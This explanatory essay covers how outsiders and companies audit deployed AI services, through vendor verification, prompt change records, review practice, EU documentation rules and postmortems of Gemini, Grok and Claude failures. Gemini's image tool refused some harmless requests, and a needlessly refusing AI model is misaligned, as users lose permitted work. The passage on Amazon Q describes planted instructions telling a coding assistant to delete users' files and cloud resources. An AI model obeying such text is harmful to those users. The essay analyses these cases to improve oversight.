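Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and other companies sell access to the models. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) says that the model's performance varies between vendors and that customers had no easy way to check it. Moonshot therefore published a test of tool calls. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a fixed set of prompts to a vendor, records the tool calls and the reason each reply ended, and compares these with results from Moonshot's own service.

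The test measures whether the vendor's model calls tools on the same prompts as the official one, and whether its calls are correctly formatted. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results from November 2025 in which the official service made 1,958 tool calls, all correctly formatted. The vendor Fireworks also made only correctly formatted calls, but it made 1,703, or 13% fewer. Both measures are necessary because a check of the format alone would have missed this difference. If the refund assistant used a service that called tools less often, it might tell customers about refunds it had never ordered.

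Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the unusual benchmark scores users complained about came from incorrect sampling settings. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons before answering, but even after that change Moonshot found widespread differences between vendors and its official service. It has since expanded its checks to six, several of which target particular parts of the system. One confirms that the service enforces the required settings, another tests how it prepares images, and a third uses long answers to expose memory faults and damage from quantization.

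Separate tests give an auditor more clues than a single distance. If a vendor fails only the image test, the fault is probably in how it prepares images. Moonshot competes with these vendors and uses its own service as the standard, so a fault in that service could make a correct vendor look wrong. Vendors can at least repeat most of the tests, because they are published.

### From a difference to its cause

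In the formula y = f(T(x; c); w), an outside auditor chooses the user's message x and sees the reply y, but cannot see the prompts and settings c, the surrounding code T or the weights w. A change in any of these can produce the same difference in y.

In the French test, the auditor found 31 messages that the refund assistant refused only in English. The cause could be an English-only blocklist, a classifier with a badly chosen threshold, or a model that learned to refuse mainly from English examples. The shop could check whether the blocklist is responsible by switching it off and repeating the test.

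A refusal that always uses exactly the same words may come from code rather than the model, and replies that always stop at the same length suggest a limit in the settings. But models can also learn stock refusals, so these clues are not conclusive.

The distance between a service and its reference is just as ambiguous. Simulations by Gao and colleagues show that quantization, watermarking and extra training all increase it. Faulty wrapper code can also make a model seem weaker than it is. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce Kimi K2's near-perfect tool calling on vLLM, a popular program for serving models. It advises users to choose versions of the model with updated chat templates, the rules for arranging messages and tool descriptions into the text a model reads. So at least part of the problem was outside the weights, but a customer would have seen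 only failed tool calls.

With an open-weight model, an auditor can test possible explanations by running the weights at lower precision, then with the wrong temperature, then with an old template, and checking which version's replies match the service's. A match would make that explanation plausible, though another change might match equally well. The auditor can't run a closed model's weights, so outsiders may learn the cause only if the provider explains it in a postmortem.

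## Change records, review and what practitioners report

A company that runs its own assistant can look up what changed instead of working out causes from the replies alone. Most developers keep their code, prompts and settings in git or a similar program, and write a short message describing each commit (a saved set of changes). In change review, a colleague reads a proposed edit before it takes effect, usually as a diff, which shows the removed and added lines with a few unchanged lines on either side (three by default in git).

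Suppose the refund shop is about to launch and somebody proposes this change:

```
- payment_endpoint: test
+ payment_endpoint: live
```

The reviewer sees that the new setting is right for a launch and approves it. But the line `confirm_refund: no` is safe only while the payment endpoint is a test copy. Nobody edited that line, so the diff doesn't show it if it is in another file or more than a few lines from the change. A year later, a second diff replaces the old model's name with the new one's. That diff also omits the 300-token limit on replies, which suited the old model.

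Both edits are correct, but each makes an unedited line wrong. A diff also omits the reason for a change and the model it was written for, unless the author adds them. A reviewer who sees a new limit of 300 tokens can't tell whether the author measured what the model needs, guessed, or copied the number from another project. Mason's structural comparison of prompt versions can distinguish a moved sentence from a reworded one, but it has the same gaps.

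### How often developers give a reason

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) found 1,262 prompt changes in 243 Python projects on GitHub by following each file's history up to August 2024. Each project had at least 50 stars (users' bookmarks), ten contributors and six months of development.

These changes came from 931 commits, and 204 of the commit messages (21.9%) mentioned the prompt at all. Of those, 142 were general, such as "Update prompts", and 62 gave some detail. So only about 7% of the commits described the prompt change specifically. Three of the 62 concerned a change of technology, as in "adjust prompt for gpt-4-turbo". (The paper sometimes gives 21.9% as the share of prompt changes, but the researchers counted commits, and one commit can change several prompts.)

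A missing message doesn't prove that nobody gave a reason, because the study covered only commit messages and the developers may have discussed the change elsewhere. The study also used a language model to find the messages that mentioned prompts, and the model may have missed some. Still, someone wondering a year later why a line exists will probably start with the commit message.

Developers added something to a prompt more than three times as often as they removed something (440 times versus 129). This may be because deleting a line feels risky when nobody knows why it is there, or because new features need new instructions. A language model classified about 60% of the commits that changed prompts as adding features, but the approach it used had reached only 51% accuracy in earlier work.

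Tafreshipour and colleagues also looked for contradictions that the edits had introduced. A language model flagged 205 changes, and two researchers confirmed 15 of them (7%), or about 1% of all the changes. The true number could be higher because the researchers didn't check the changes the model hadn't flagged. In one case, a prompt asked for code in chunks of 400 lines and ended with "Generate the next 400 lines". A developer changed the first number to 150 and left the second. If more than three lines separate the two sentences, an ordinary diff would not have shown the reviewer the second one.

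The researchers then tried to test whether prompt changes had the intended effect. Of 101 projects with documented changes, they could run both the old and new prompts in only seven. Many of the others had no tests for the code that calls the model, or needed inputs that existed only while the program ran. In those seven, the replies changed as intended in four, stayed the same in two, and changed in an unintended way in one. With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The 94 projects they couldn't run are more informative, because reviewers there may often have had little to go on except the text.

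### Assumptions that developers write down

Some developers state their assumptions in code comments. For *Self-Claimed Assumptions in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), Yang, Liang and colleagues searched the comments in nine popular libraries for building neural networks for "assume" and related words. They found 3,084 stated assumptions in 1,775 files, about 3.6% of the total. TensorFlow, the largest library, had 1,460, and the much smaller Keras had 8.

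The researchers sorted the assumptions into valid, invalid, conditional (true only in some circumstances) and unknown. They classed most as valid, but they did so whenever the comment gave no sign of doubt, so an auditor still has to check these assumptions. In one TensorFlow comment, a developer wrote, "Looks like there is an assumption that weight has only one user", and added that the developers should write a check. Until someone writes that check, the assumption remains hidden, even though the comment records it.

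A false assumption of this kind can take a lot of time and effort to resolve. TensorFlow's code was written as if any tensor (an array of numbers) could be copied between devices. Some kinds could not, and users' programs failed. One of the resulting reports stayed open for more than nine months and involved 17 people.

Assumptions stated in several places are also harder to update. Of the 3,084 assumptions, 806 repeated the text of another. Two TensorFlow comments state the same assumption about a function's inputs, but one refers to "both operands" and the other to "the two operands". A developer who searches for either phrase after the assumption changes will miss the other comment.

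Automated tools can find statements like these. Yang, Liang and Ma (2024), in *An exploratory study on automatic identification of assumptions*, tested several models on 15,354 sentences from the change records and issue reports of TensorFlow and Keras. A third of the sentences contained a stated assumption, a third a possible one (such as a guess or an expectation), and a third neither. ALBERT, a small language model, achieved an F1 score of 0.96, while the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, achieved 0.89. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 1.)

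This result is less impressive than it seems, because a sentence could count as a stated assumption only if it contained a word such as "assume", which an ordinary text search would find. As with Tencent's scanner, a larger share of the warnings would also be false in real records, where assumptions are rarer than in the test set. The researchers left out unstated assumptions because the text gives no explicit clue to them.

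### Shortcuts that developers admit

Programmers also leave notes about work they have put off, often beginning with "TODO", which researchers call self-admitted technical debt. Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, collected 6,042 of these notes from Python files that use language models, and labelled a sample of 998 by hand. Of the sample, 66 were about prompts, 45 about model settings such as temperature, and 43 about the libraries that connect programs to models. More than 80% fitted none of the study's five categories for language models.

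Some of the notes contain assumptions that will become outdated. In one, the assumed cost is $0.00006 per token, which is right only until the price changes. Another records that a check was switched off after a library component was phased out, much as the refund shop switched off its confirmation step. The files date from January 2024 or earlier, so many of the models they were written for have probably been retired.

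Developers may never return to the notes they leave about shortcuts in their code. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 language-model projects with 159 other machine-learning projects and 159 projects without machine learning. In the language-model projects, developers removed 49.1% of all notes, but they removed the first note added to a file in only 4.2% of cases. The earliest shortcuts could be the hardest to undo, because later code depends on them.

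But the program that identified the notes was often wrong. The researchers read 377 of them and found that developers hadn't admitted any debt in 166 (44%). Developers have little reason to delete an ordinary comment, so these errors may make real debts look more permanent than they are. In the main comparison, the program flagged about 4% of comments in both the language-model projects and the other machine-learning projects, but this shows similar amounts of debt only if the program was wrong equally often in both. Of the 143 notes the researchers could classify, 11.2% belonged to a new category, model dependency debt.

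*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that developers never record most prompt debt in comments. If nobody has specified what a prompt should do, no result counts as a failure, so developers have no visible problem to admit to. The paper adds that prompts look self-documenting because they are in ordinary language. That seems right for the refund assistant. Anyone can understand the instruction to treat a silent command as successful, but it doesn't identify the command, model or fault it was meant for.

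### What people in different roles don't tell each other

Interviews can uncover assumptions that were never recorded in a file. For *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021) interviewed 20 people who had developed or deployed working machine-learning systems. They define a mismatch as a problem with harmful results that arises because data scientists, software engineers or operations staff make an incorrect assumption about part of the system, and that shared information would have prevented.

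The interviews, held between November 2019 and July 2020, produced 140 mismatches. Since one mismatch can have several causes, the researchers counted 232 pieces of missing information:

| Missing information about | Share | Most common example |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 36% | Test cases and data, or a specification (equal) |
| The environment it runs in | 16% | Logs and measurements from live use |
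| Its task and purpose | 15% | The business goal |
| Raw data | 10% | How and when somebody collected it |
| The environment where engineers integrate the model | 9% | Programming languages and libraries |
| Data in live use | 8% | Statistics for comparison with the training data |
| Training data | 6% | How somebody prepared it |

One software engineer could never get the data scientists to provide a description of the model's components or reasonable tests for them. A data scientist described being asked to explain a bad prediction in the live system, but could not do so without the input that had caused it.

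The study's definition excludes faults that arose within one team and faults that sharing information couldn't have solved, so these numbers don't measure what share of all failures comes from poor communication. The sample is also limited, because the interviewees were contacts of the researchers and most were data scientists.

To check the categories, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 31 people about which information was important to share, but 15 of them had already taken part in the interviews. All 16 data scientists rated the model's evaluation results as important or very important, compared with 8 of the 10 software engineers. All five people in operations or other roles rated the model's system requirements that highly, compared with 12 of the 16 data scientists and 7 of the 10 software engineers. People tend to value what they need for their own work, which would explain these differences,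 but with groups this small they could easily be chance (for the evaluation results, p = 0.14).

Measurements from live use caused 20 of the problems described in the interviews, yet they received the most "not important" ratings in the survey. Lewis and colleagues suggest this was because few operations staff answered the survey. When they asked interviewees to suggest operations colleagues, most couldn't identify one on their team.

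When the paper appeared, the researchers were still planning to turn the categories into machine-readable descriptors, files in which each team records facts about its part of the system in a standard format. A program could then use rules to compare facts from different teams. In the refund shop, one team's file might record that 95% of the new model's replies are shorter than 420 tokens, and another's that the limit is 300. A rule that the limit must not be lower than the usual length would catch the mismatch before any customer lost the return address. Teams would have to keep the files up to date, and a company that rents its model would have to measure the reply length itself or trust the provider.

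### When a change avoids review

Review can protect a system only if every change goes through it. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement on X the next day, xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, and said the person had circumvented it.

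There had been an earlier case in February 2025, when xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had changed Grok's prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. In both cases, someone could evidently still make a change without review, though a reviewer at xAI might have assumed that the rule requiring review prevented this.

After the May incident, xAI promised to add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review, to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The checks address the cause most directly, while the other two measures would help people notice a bad change after it had taken effect. Publication works only if the published text matches the prompt in use, and in another Grok failure that July it did not. xAI could check for a mismatch automatically by comparing the live prompt with the last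 approved version every few minutes and raising an alarm if they differ.

In July 2025, an outsider got a change into the published version of Amazon's Q Developer extension, which adds a coding assistant to a popular code editor. The change contained instructions for the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a setting in its build system had given an access token too many permissions, and the release process then included the change automatically. That process evidently relied on the assumption that anything in the official code had been approved, and review did not stop the change. Amazon reported that the instructions failed to run because the attacker had made a syntax error, and it replaced the affected version.

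Neither incident shows whether reviewers would have recognised the bad change, since it seems that none of them saw it. Reviewers can also read a faulty change and approve it, as they did with a later bug in Claude Code.

### A review record

A company can add what the diff omits by keeping a short record for each risky line. A useful record gives the premise, an owner, a check and the condition under which it expires. For the line that switches off the refund assistant's confirmation step, it might look like this:

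| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Line | `confirm_refund: no` |
| Reason | Testers run hundreds of refunds a day and can't confirm each one |
| Premise | The payment endpoint is a test copy, so a wrong refund moves no real money |
| Owner | Head of the payments team |
| Check | At every start, the program asks the payment service whether it is in test mode, and stops if it isn't |
| Expires | When anybody changes `payment_endpoint`, or after 90 days |

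The expiry condition covers the launch. Whenever somebody proposes a change, a small program can read the records and attach this one to any diff that touches `payment_endpoint`, so that the reviewer would see both lines together. For a prompt line that corrects a model's tendency, the expiry condition would usually be a change of model.

The check is a backup in case nobody reads the record. It has to query the payment service directly, because a setting named "test" could contain a live address. The owner is a role instead of a named person because the record may still be needed after someone leaves.

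If the shop required a record for every line, people would probably copy old entries or write "n/a". It could require records only for lines that switch off a safeguard, describe an outside service or work around a model's weakness. Even then, teams may not keep writing the records. *What are the Machine Learning best practices reported by practitioners* (Mojica-Hanke, Bayona and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier survey in which machine-learning teams adopted general software-engineering practices less often than specialised machine-learning ones.

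In their 2021 study of stated assumptions, Yang and colleagues likewise recommend that developers record assumptions in a template and add checks for the important ones. They didn't test whether this prevents failures. Developers also can't record a premise that nobody has noticed. Whoever wrote the English blocklist could fill in every field and still not think of French, although a reviewer who has to approve the "premise" field might think of it.

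### What EU law requires providers to document

Writing down assumptions will become a legal duty for some systems. The European Union's AI Act classes certain AI systems as high-risk, including those used for hiring and for judging people's creditworthiness. The provider, roughly the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, must prepare technical documentation with the contents listed in Annex IV before the system goes on the market, and must keep it up to date.

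The provider must describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", including assumptions about the people it intends the system to be used on. It must also explain how the software components build on one another, describe the relevant changes it makes over the system's lifetime, and include dated and signed test reports. Article 10, on data, covers assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent.

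Amazon's abandoned hiring tool shows how this documentation could help. A provider that removes applicants' names might assume the model can no longer infer their gender. If the documentation states that assumption, an inspector can ask how the provider tested it. But Annex IV doesn't require an owner, a check or an expiry condition for each assumption, and a provider can document only the assumptions it knows about. The documentation is for the authorities, so customers and outside researchers may never see it.

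The refund assistant would almost certainly not count as high-risk. For systems that do, the duties were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for those built into products already covered by EU safety law. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, so their providers will need good change records to show whether it has.

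## What postmortems of failures in service show

Outsiders rarely see a company's change records or technical documentation, but some companies publish postmortems, their own accounts of a failure, its causes and its remedies. Google, xAI and Anthropic have published postmortems on four episodes between 2024 and 2026. For each one, a reader can ask what the false assumption was, where it was written, how it became false, which checks missed it and what exposed it.

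### Gemini's pictures of people

In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that made pictures of people. About three weeks later, it switched that ability off after complaints that the pictures misrepresented the race of historical figures (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024).

Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, or of a person walking a dog, may well want to see a range of people, so Google tuned the feature to show one. The hidden assumption was that every request is like these, which is false when a user specifies a type of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", or asks for people in a particular historical setting.

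Raghavan doesn't say where this assumption was. "Tuned" could mean that Google trained a model to vary the people in its pictures, or that the app added instructions to each request. An auditor with direct access to Imagen 2, the image model behind the feature, could have sent it the same requests without going through the app. If Imagen 2 alone had drawn the historical figures accurately, the fault would have been in the wrapper.

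The assumption was wrong from the first day, and this became obvious once enough people had asked for historical scenes. Raghavan also says that, over time, the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests, but he does not explain why.

Raghavan doesn't describe the tests Google ran before the launch, but he lists the problems it was trying to avoid: violent or sexually explicit images, depictions of real people, and pictures that show people of only one ethnicity. A test set built from that list would treat more variety as better, so it could not detect when there was too much. His examples suggest a better test that includes open requests, requests for a specified type of person, and requests about a historical setting, and counts variety as a success only for the open requests.

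Users found the fault, and Google immediately stopped generating all pictures of people, including accurate ones. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

### Grok's retired instructions

On X, anyone can tag @grok in a post and xAI's chatbot will reply in public. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot had added deprecated instructions to its input. xAI had attributed the incident two months earlier to an unauthorised prompt change.

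Developers often retire code without deleting it. Leaving this deprecated code in place is safe only if nothing will run it. Probably no file stated that assumption, and it became false at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, when the update took effect.

xAI then used ablations to find which of the restored instructions were responsible, and identified three. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. These lines rest on a premise of their own, that the tone of a post is worth matching. This does no harm in a thread about football. In a thread that contained hate speech, according to xAI, the instructions led Grok to reinforce it.

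xAI's statement describes evaluations and red-teaming that it carries out before releasing changes to the bot, including tests of the system prompt against different kinds of X user. It doesn't explain how the update got past them. One possibility is that these tests covered new models and deliberate edits to the prompt, while this update changed the prompt indirectly, through code that few people would have thought of as part of it.

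Outsiders could not have found the lines in advance. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison notes that the line about political correctness does not appear in xAI's published prompt history. Staff updated that history by hand, and he recommends updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Automatic updates would have to publish the final text that the model receives, because copying only the official prompt file would still have missed instructions that other code added later.

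xAI says it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. It disabled the bot that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update. Since the replies were public and shocking, anyone on X could see that something was wrong.

The restored lines may not be the whole explanation. xAI published no figures for its ablations, so outsiders can't judge how much each line contributed. xAI also describes the cause as independent of the underlying language model. If removing a line stops the behaviour, the line was necessary in that system, but a different model might have behaved well with the same line. Running the three lines with several models would test this.

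An OECD incident database entry dated 6 July, the day before the update, reports that Grok repeated stereotypes about Jewish executives in Hollywood (*Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* (2025)). The entry's summary is machine-written and very short, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the restored lines made an existing tendency much worse.

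xAI deleted the instructions, reorganised the code and promised to publish the new prompt. But the failure had already left traces outside the system. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's account of a later fault in Grok 4, a newer model. When a user asked for its surname, the model, which has none, searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". Grok's search relied on the assumption that pages about Grok are a sound source for what Grok is called. Deleting three lines from a prompt could not make that true, because the posts about them were still online.

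### Three faults in the software that serves Claude

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse replies. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

The longest-lasting failure was in routing. Anthropic was preparing servers for requests of up to a million tokens, and the system relied on shorter requests going elsewhere. From 5 August, the routing code sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the long-request servers. A routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across servers, followed on 29 August. It was not meant to affect which type of server a request reached, but in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong type. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests.

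About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. This is far higher than the share of requests that were misrouted, because each person sends many. For example, if each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 50 would have a 33% chance of at least one misrouted request (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). The actual chances were not independent, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the server that had answered earlier ones, so some people had many messages misrouted in a row while others had none.

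On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use Google's TPU chips. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who wrote in English received a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the answer, and some received code with obvious syntax errors.

The third fault, in the code that chooses each token, came from removing an old repair. It developed in six steps:

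1. Before drawing a token, Anthropic's sampling software discards the unlikely ones. It keeps the likeliest tokens, up to the point where their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99.
2. Anthropic's models compute these probabilities as 16-bit numbers, which are accurate to only two or three digits. The TPU's processor works naturally with 32-bit numbers. The compiler, which translates code for the chip, could therefore convert some operations to 32 bits to save time, and a setting allowed this by default.
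3. Two operations that should have agreed on the likeliest token could then disagree. As a simplified example, suppose its probability is 0.4012, which becomes 0.4004 in 16 bits. One operation finds that the highest probability is 0.4012. The next keeps only tokens that reach this value, but it reads the rounded 0.4004 and discards the best token.
4. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the likeliest token sometimes disappeared when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. They added a workaround.
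5. In August 2025, having traced the problem to the mismatch in precision, they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which they believed they no longer needed.
6. The workaround had also been hiding another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the likeliest tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely of them. With certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, it returned completely wrong results. Once the workaround was gone, these errors reached users.

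The engineers had assumed the workaround did only what they had added it to do. The kind of review record that suits the refund assistant's confirmation step might not have helped. The recorded reason would have been "the most likely token disappears at temperature zero" and the expiry condition "when somebody fixes the mismatch", so a reviewer would have approved removing the workaround. Finding the bug required comparing the old and new code on the same probabilities, across many configurations.

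During the investigation, engineers found another outdated assumption. Anthropic had chosen the approximate method because the exact one was too slow. When the engineers tried the exact method again, it was now fast enough, so they switched to it.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes one wrong word and then corrects itself can still pass a test that scores only the final answer. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the bad replies.

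The sampling bug was especially hard to reproduce. It could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests (small automatic tests of one piece of code). The test that Anthropic showed for the compiler bug only printed its results and would not have flagged an error. His criticism is reasonable, because whether a function has found the largest number in a list has a definite answer, and testing it doesn't require noisy judgements about the quality of a reply. But a unit test could easily have missed the bug too, unless it happened to use a configuration that triggered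 it.

User reports began in early August and were frequent enough by the end of the month for Anthropic to open an investigation. In its first public notice, which covered only part of the problem, the company said that quality had fallen for 56.5 hours up to 28 August because of a change to the serving software, which it had since reversed for the model Opus 4.1 (Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*). Judging by the dates, this change was probably the faulty TPU configuration, which continued to affect Sonnet 4 until 2 September. If so, engineers had corrected the fault for one model before finding it in another.

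Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, though the fix took another two weeks to reach every platform. It added a test for unexpected characters and promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and to run them continuously on its live systems as well.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Six months later, users of Claude Code complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes made to the wrapper in March and April 2026. The API that other developers use was unaffected, so evaluations that send requests directly to it would not have detected the problems.

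On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. The change rested on the assumption that users would prefer faster, slightly less intelligent responses, and that those who didn't would change the setting. Users soon said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April it restored high effort as the default. The tests couldn't show how much users would mind the loss of quality, even if they measured the loss correctly.

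On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code resumes idle sessions. Claude Code normally sends the model its own earlier reasoning so that it can see why it made each edit. The servers also cache a processed copy of recent input, which makes the next message cheaper. That copy is lost after an hour without activity, so Anthropic planned to delete the old reasoning once, at that point, to reduce the text the servers had to process again.

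The code relied on the assumption that the deletion instruction would apply to a single request, but a bug made it apply to every later request in the session. If a user came back from lunch and sent three messages, by the third the model had its reasoning from the second but not the first. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, it lost even the reasoning behind the work in progress. The model kept working, but it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic believes the constant deletions also made the cache useless, which would explain why some customers reached their usage limits unusually quickly.

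This bug passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole program), automated verification and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made it harder to reproduce. A change to how the program displays reasoning also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

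Anthropic calls idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimates that he spends more time in idle sessions than in new ones, and he had 11 open when he wrote. He may be unusual, but anyone who tests only with new sessions is assuming that customers also start a new one every time.

### Whether a better reviewer would have caught the bug

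After fixing the bug on 10 April, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer again on the changes that had introduced it. With access to all the necessary code repositories, the reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but missed it when it used Opus 4.6. Access to all the repositories matters because the bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code, the API and the software that handles reasoning, and a reviewer who sees only one of these can find every line reasonable.

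This is encouraging but doesn't show that Opus 4.7 would have prevented the failure. Anthropic released the model on 16 April, after the fix. It tested the reviewer on a change it already knew was faulty, and doesn't report how many times it ran the test or how many false warnings the reviewer gives on sound changes. Anthropic also doesn't say whether Opus 4.7 would have missed the bug without the extra repositories, so the effect of the added context is unknown. Running both models with and without the extra repositories, on a mix of faulty and sound changes, would answer most of these questions.

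### The length limit

The last change came with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write more than its predecessor. Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task required more. The assumption was that the model could write less without performing worse. There is reason to doubt this, since Anthropic says the model's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems.

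Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the earlier complaints, Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April, four days after introducing it.

The evidence against the limit is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks, and detecting a drop of that size can take hundreds. If it ran many evaluations, one could easily show a drop by chance, although the drop in both models makes that somewhat less likely. Anthropic also writes that the limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes, which it doesn't name. Removing the limit was still sensible, because the company could test it further without exposing customers to the risk.

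The limit was a response to the habits of Opus 4.7, but Claude Code also applied it to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has since told its developers to restrict such changes to the model that needs them. It has also promised to evaluate every prompt change separately for each model, to continue its ablations, and to have more of its staff use exactly the version customers have. Changes that could reduce intelligence will go through a longer trial and a gradual release.

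Some users doubted that Anthropic had removed the limit. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that a Reddit user found instructions about brevity in the prompt after the announced removal. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the ones Anthropic said it had removed. Both accounts could therefore be right, since Anthropic could have removed one line and left several similar ones. The user also wrote a program to counteract these instructions and reported better results, which InfoQ takes as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the program tried to correct five problems at once, and one person's impression is weak evidence for any of them.

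### How long each fault lasted

| Fault | In service for | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini: a range of people in every picture | About 3 weeks | Public complaints |
| Grok: retired instructions | 16 hours | Shocking public replies |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 30 days | User reports |
| Claude: improbable tokens | 8 days | An investigation that followed user reports |
| Claude: sampling bug | About 9 days (Haiku 3.5), 17 (Opus 3) | The same investigation, then more user reports |
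| Claude Code: lower effort | 34 days | User reports |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 15 days | User reports |
| Claude Code: length limit | 4 days | Ablation |

These times run from the start of each fault to the first fix or pause, so the companies must have noticed each fault somewhat sooner. The most offensive behaviour lasted the shortest time. The faults that lasted a month made replies somewhat worse, which any one user could blame on bad luck or a badly worded request. The length limit is an exception, but Anthropic was already investigating when it introduced it. Without the complaints about the two earlier changes, the limit might have stayed much longer.

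Users gave the first warning in most of these cases, but their reports were hard to interpret. Anthropic writes in both of its postmortems that it could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. People also seem to become harder to please. Rzeczpospolita's *Czy inteligencja botów obniża się?* reports that Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed more than 1.2 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes that rated both replies as bad averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024, when models were improving quickly and visitors may have been raising their standards to match.

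A company that compares complaints before and after a change could therefore see an increase that the change didn't cause. A gradual release avoids this problem. If half the users get the new version and half keep the old one, rising standards should affect both halves, so any difference between them is more likely to come from the change. Recording technical details with each complaint would also help. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code affected different people at different times, which made the reports look like a general decline. If engineers had been able to sort complaints by how long the session had been idle, they might have noticed the deleted reasoning.

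Outsiders can collect better evidence than complaints. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that the agent had gone from reading code before changing it to editing sooner, and that its reasoning had become shallower. She published her analysis on 2 April, eight days before Anthropic fixed the deletion bug, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026).

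In her title she blamed updates in February, but Anthropic dates its first harmful change to 4 March. She may have misjudged the date, or Anthropic may not have reported another cause. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that one February change she suspected only hid the model's reasoning from the screen, without affecting the reasoning itself. He may be right, but Anthropic later found that a change to the display of reasoning had suppressed the deletion bug in most command-line sessions, so anyone looking for the bug could not safely ignore the display.

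Complaints are also a poor way to find faults that users don't notice or don't mind. The refund assistant's customer in Toronto has little reason to report the wrong currency, because her refund was worth more than she had paid.

### Failures that never get a postmortem

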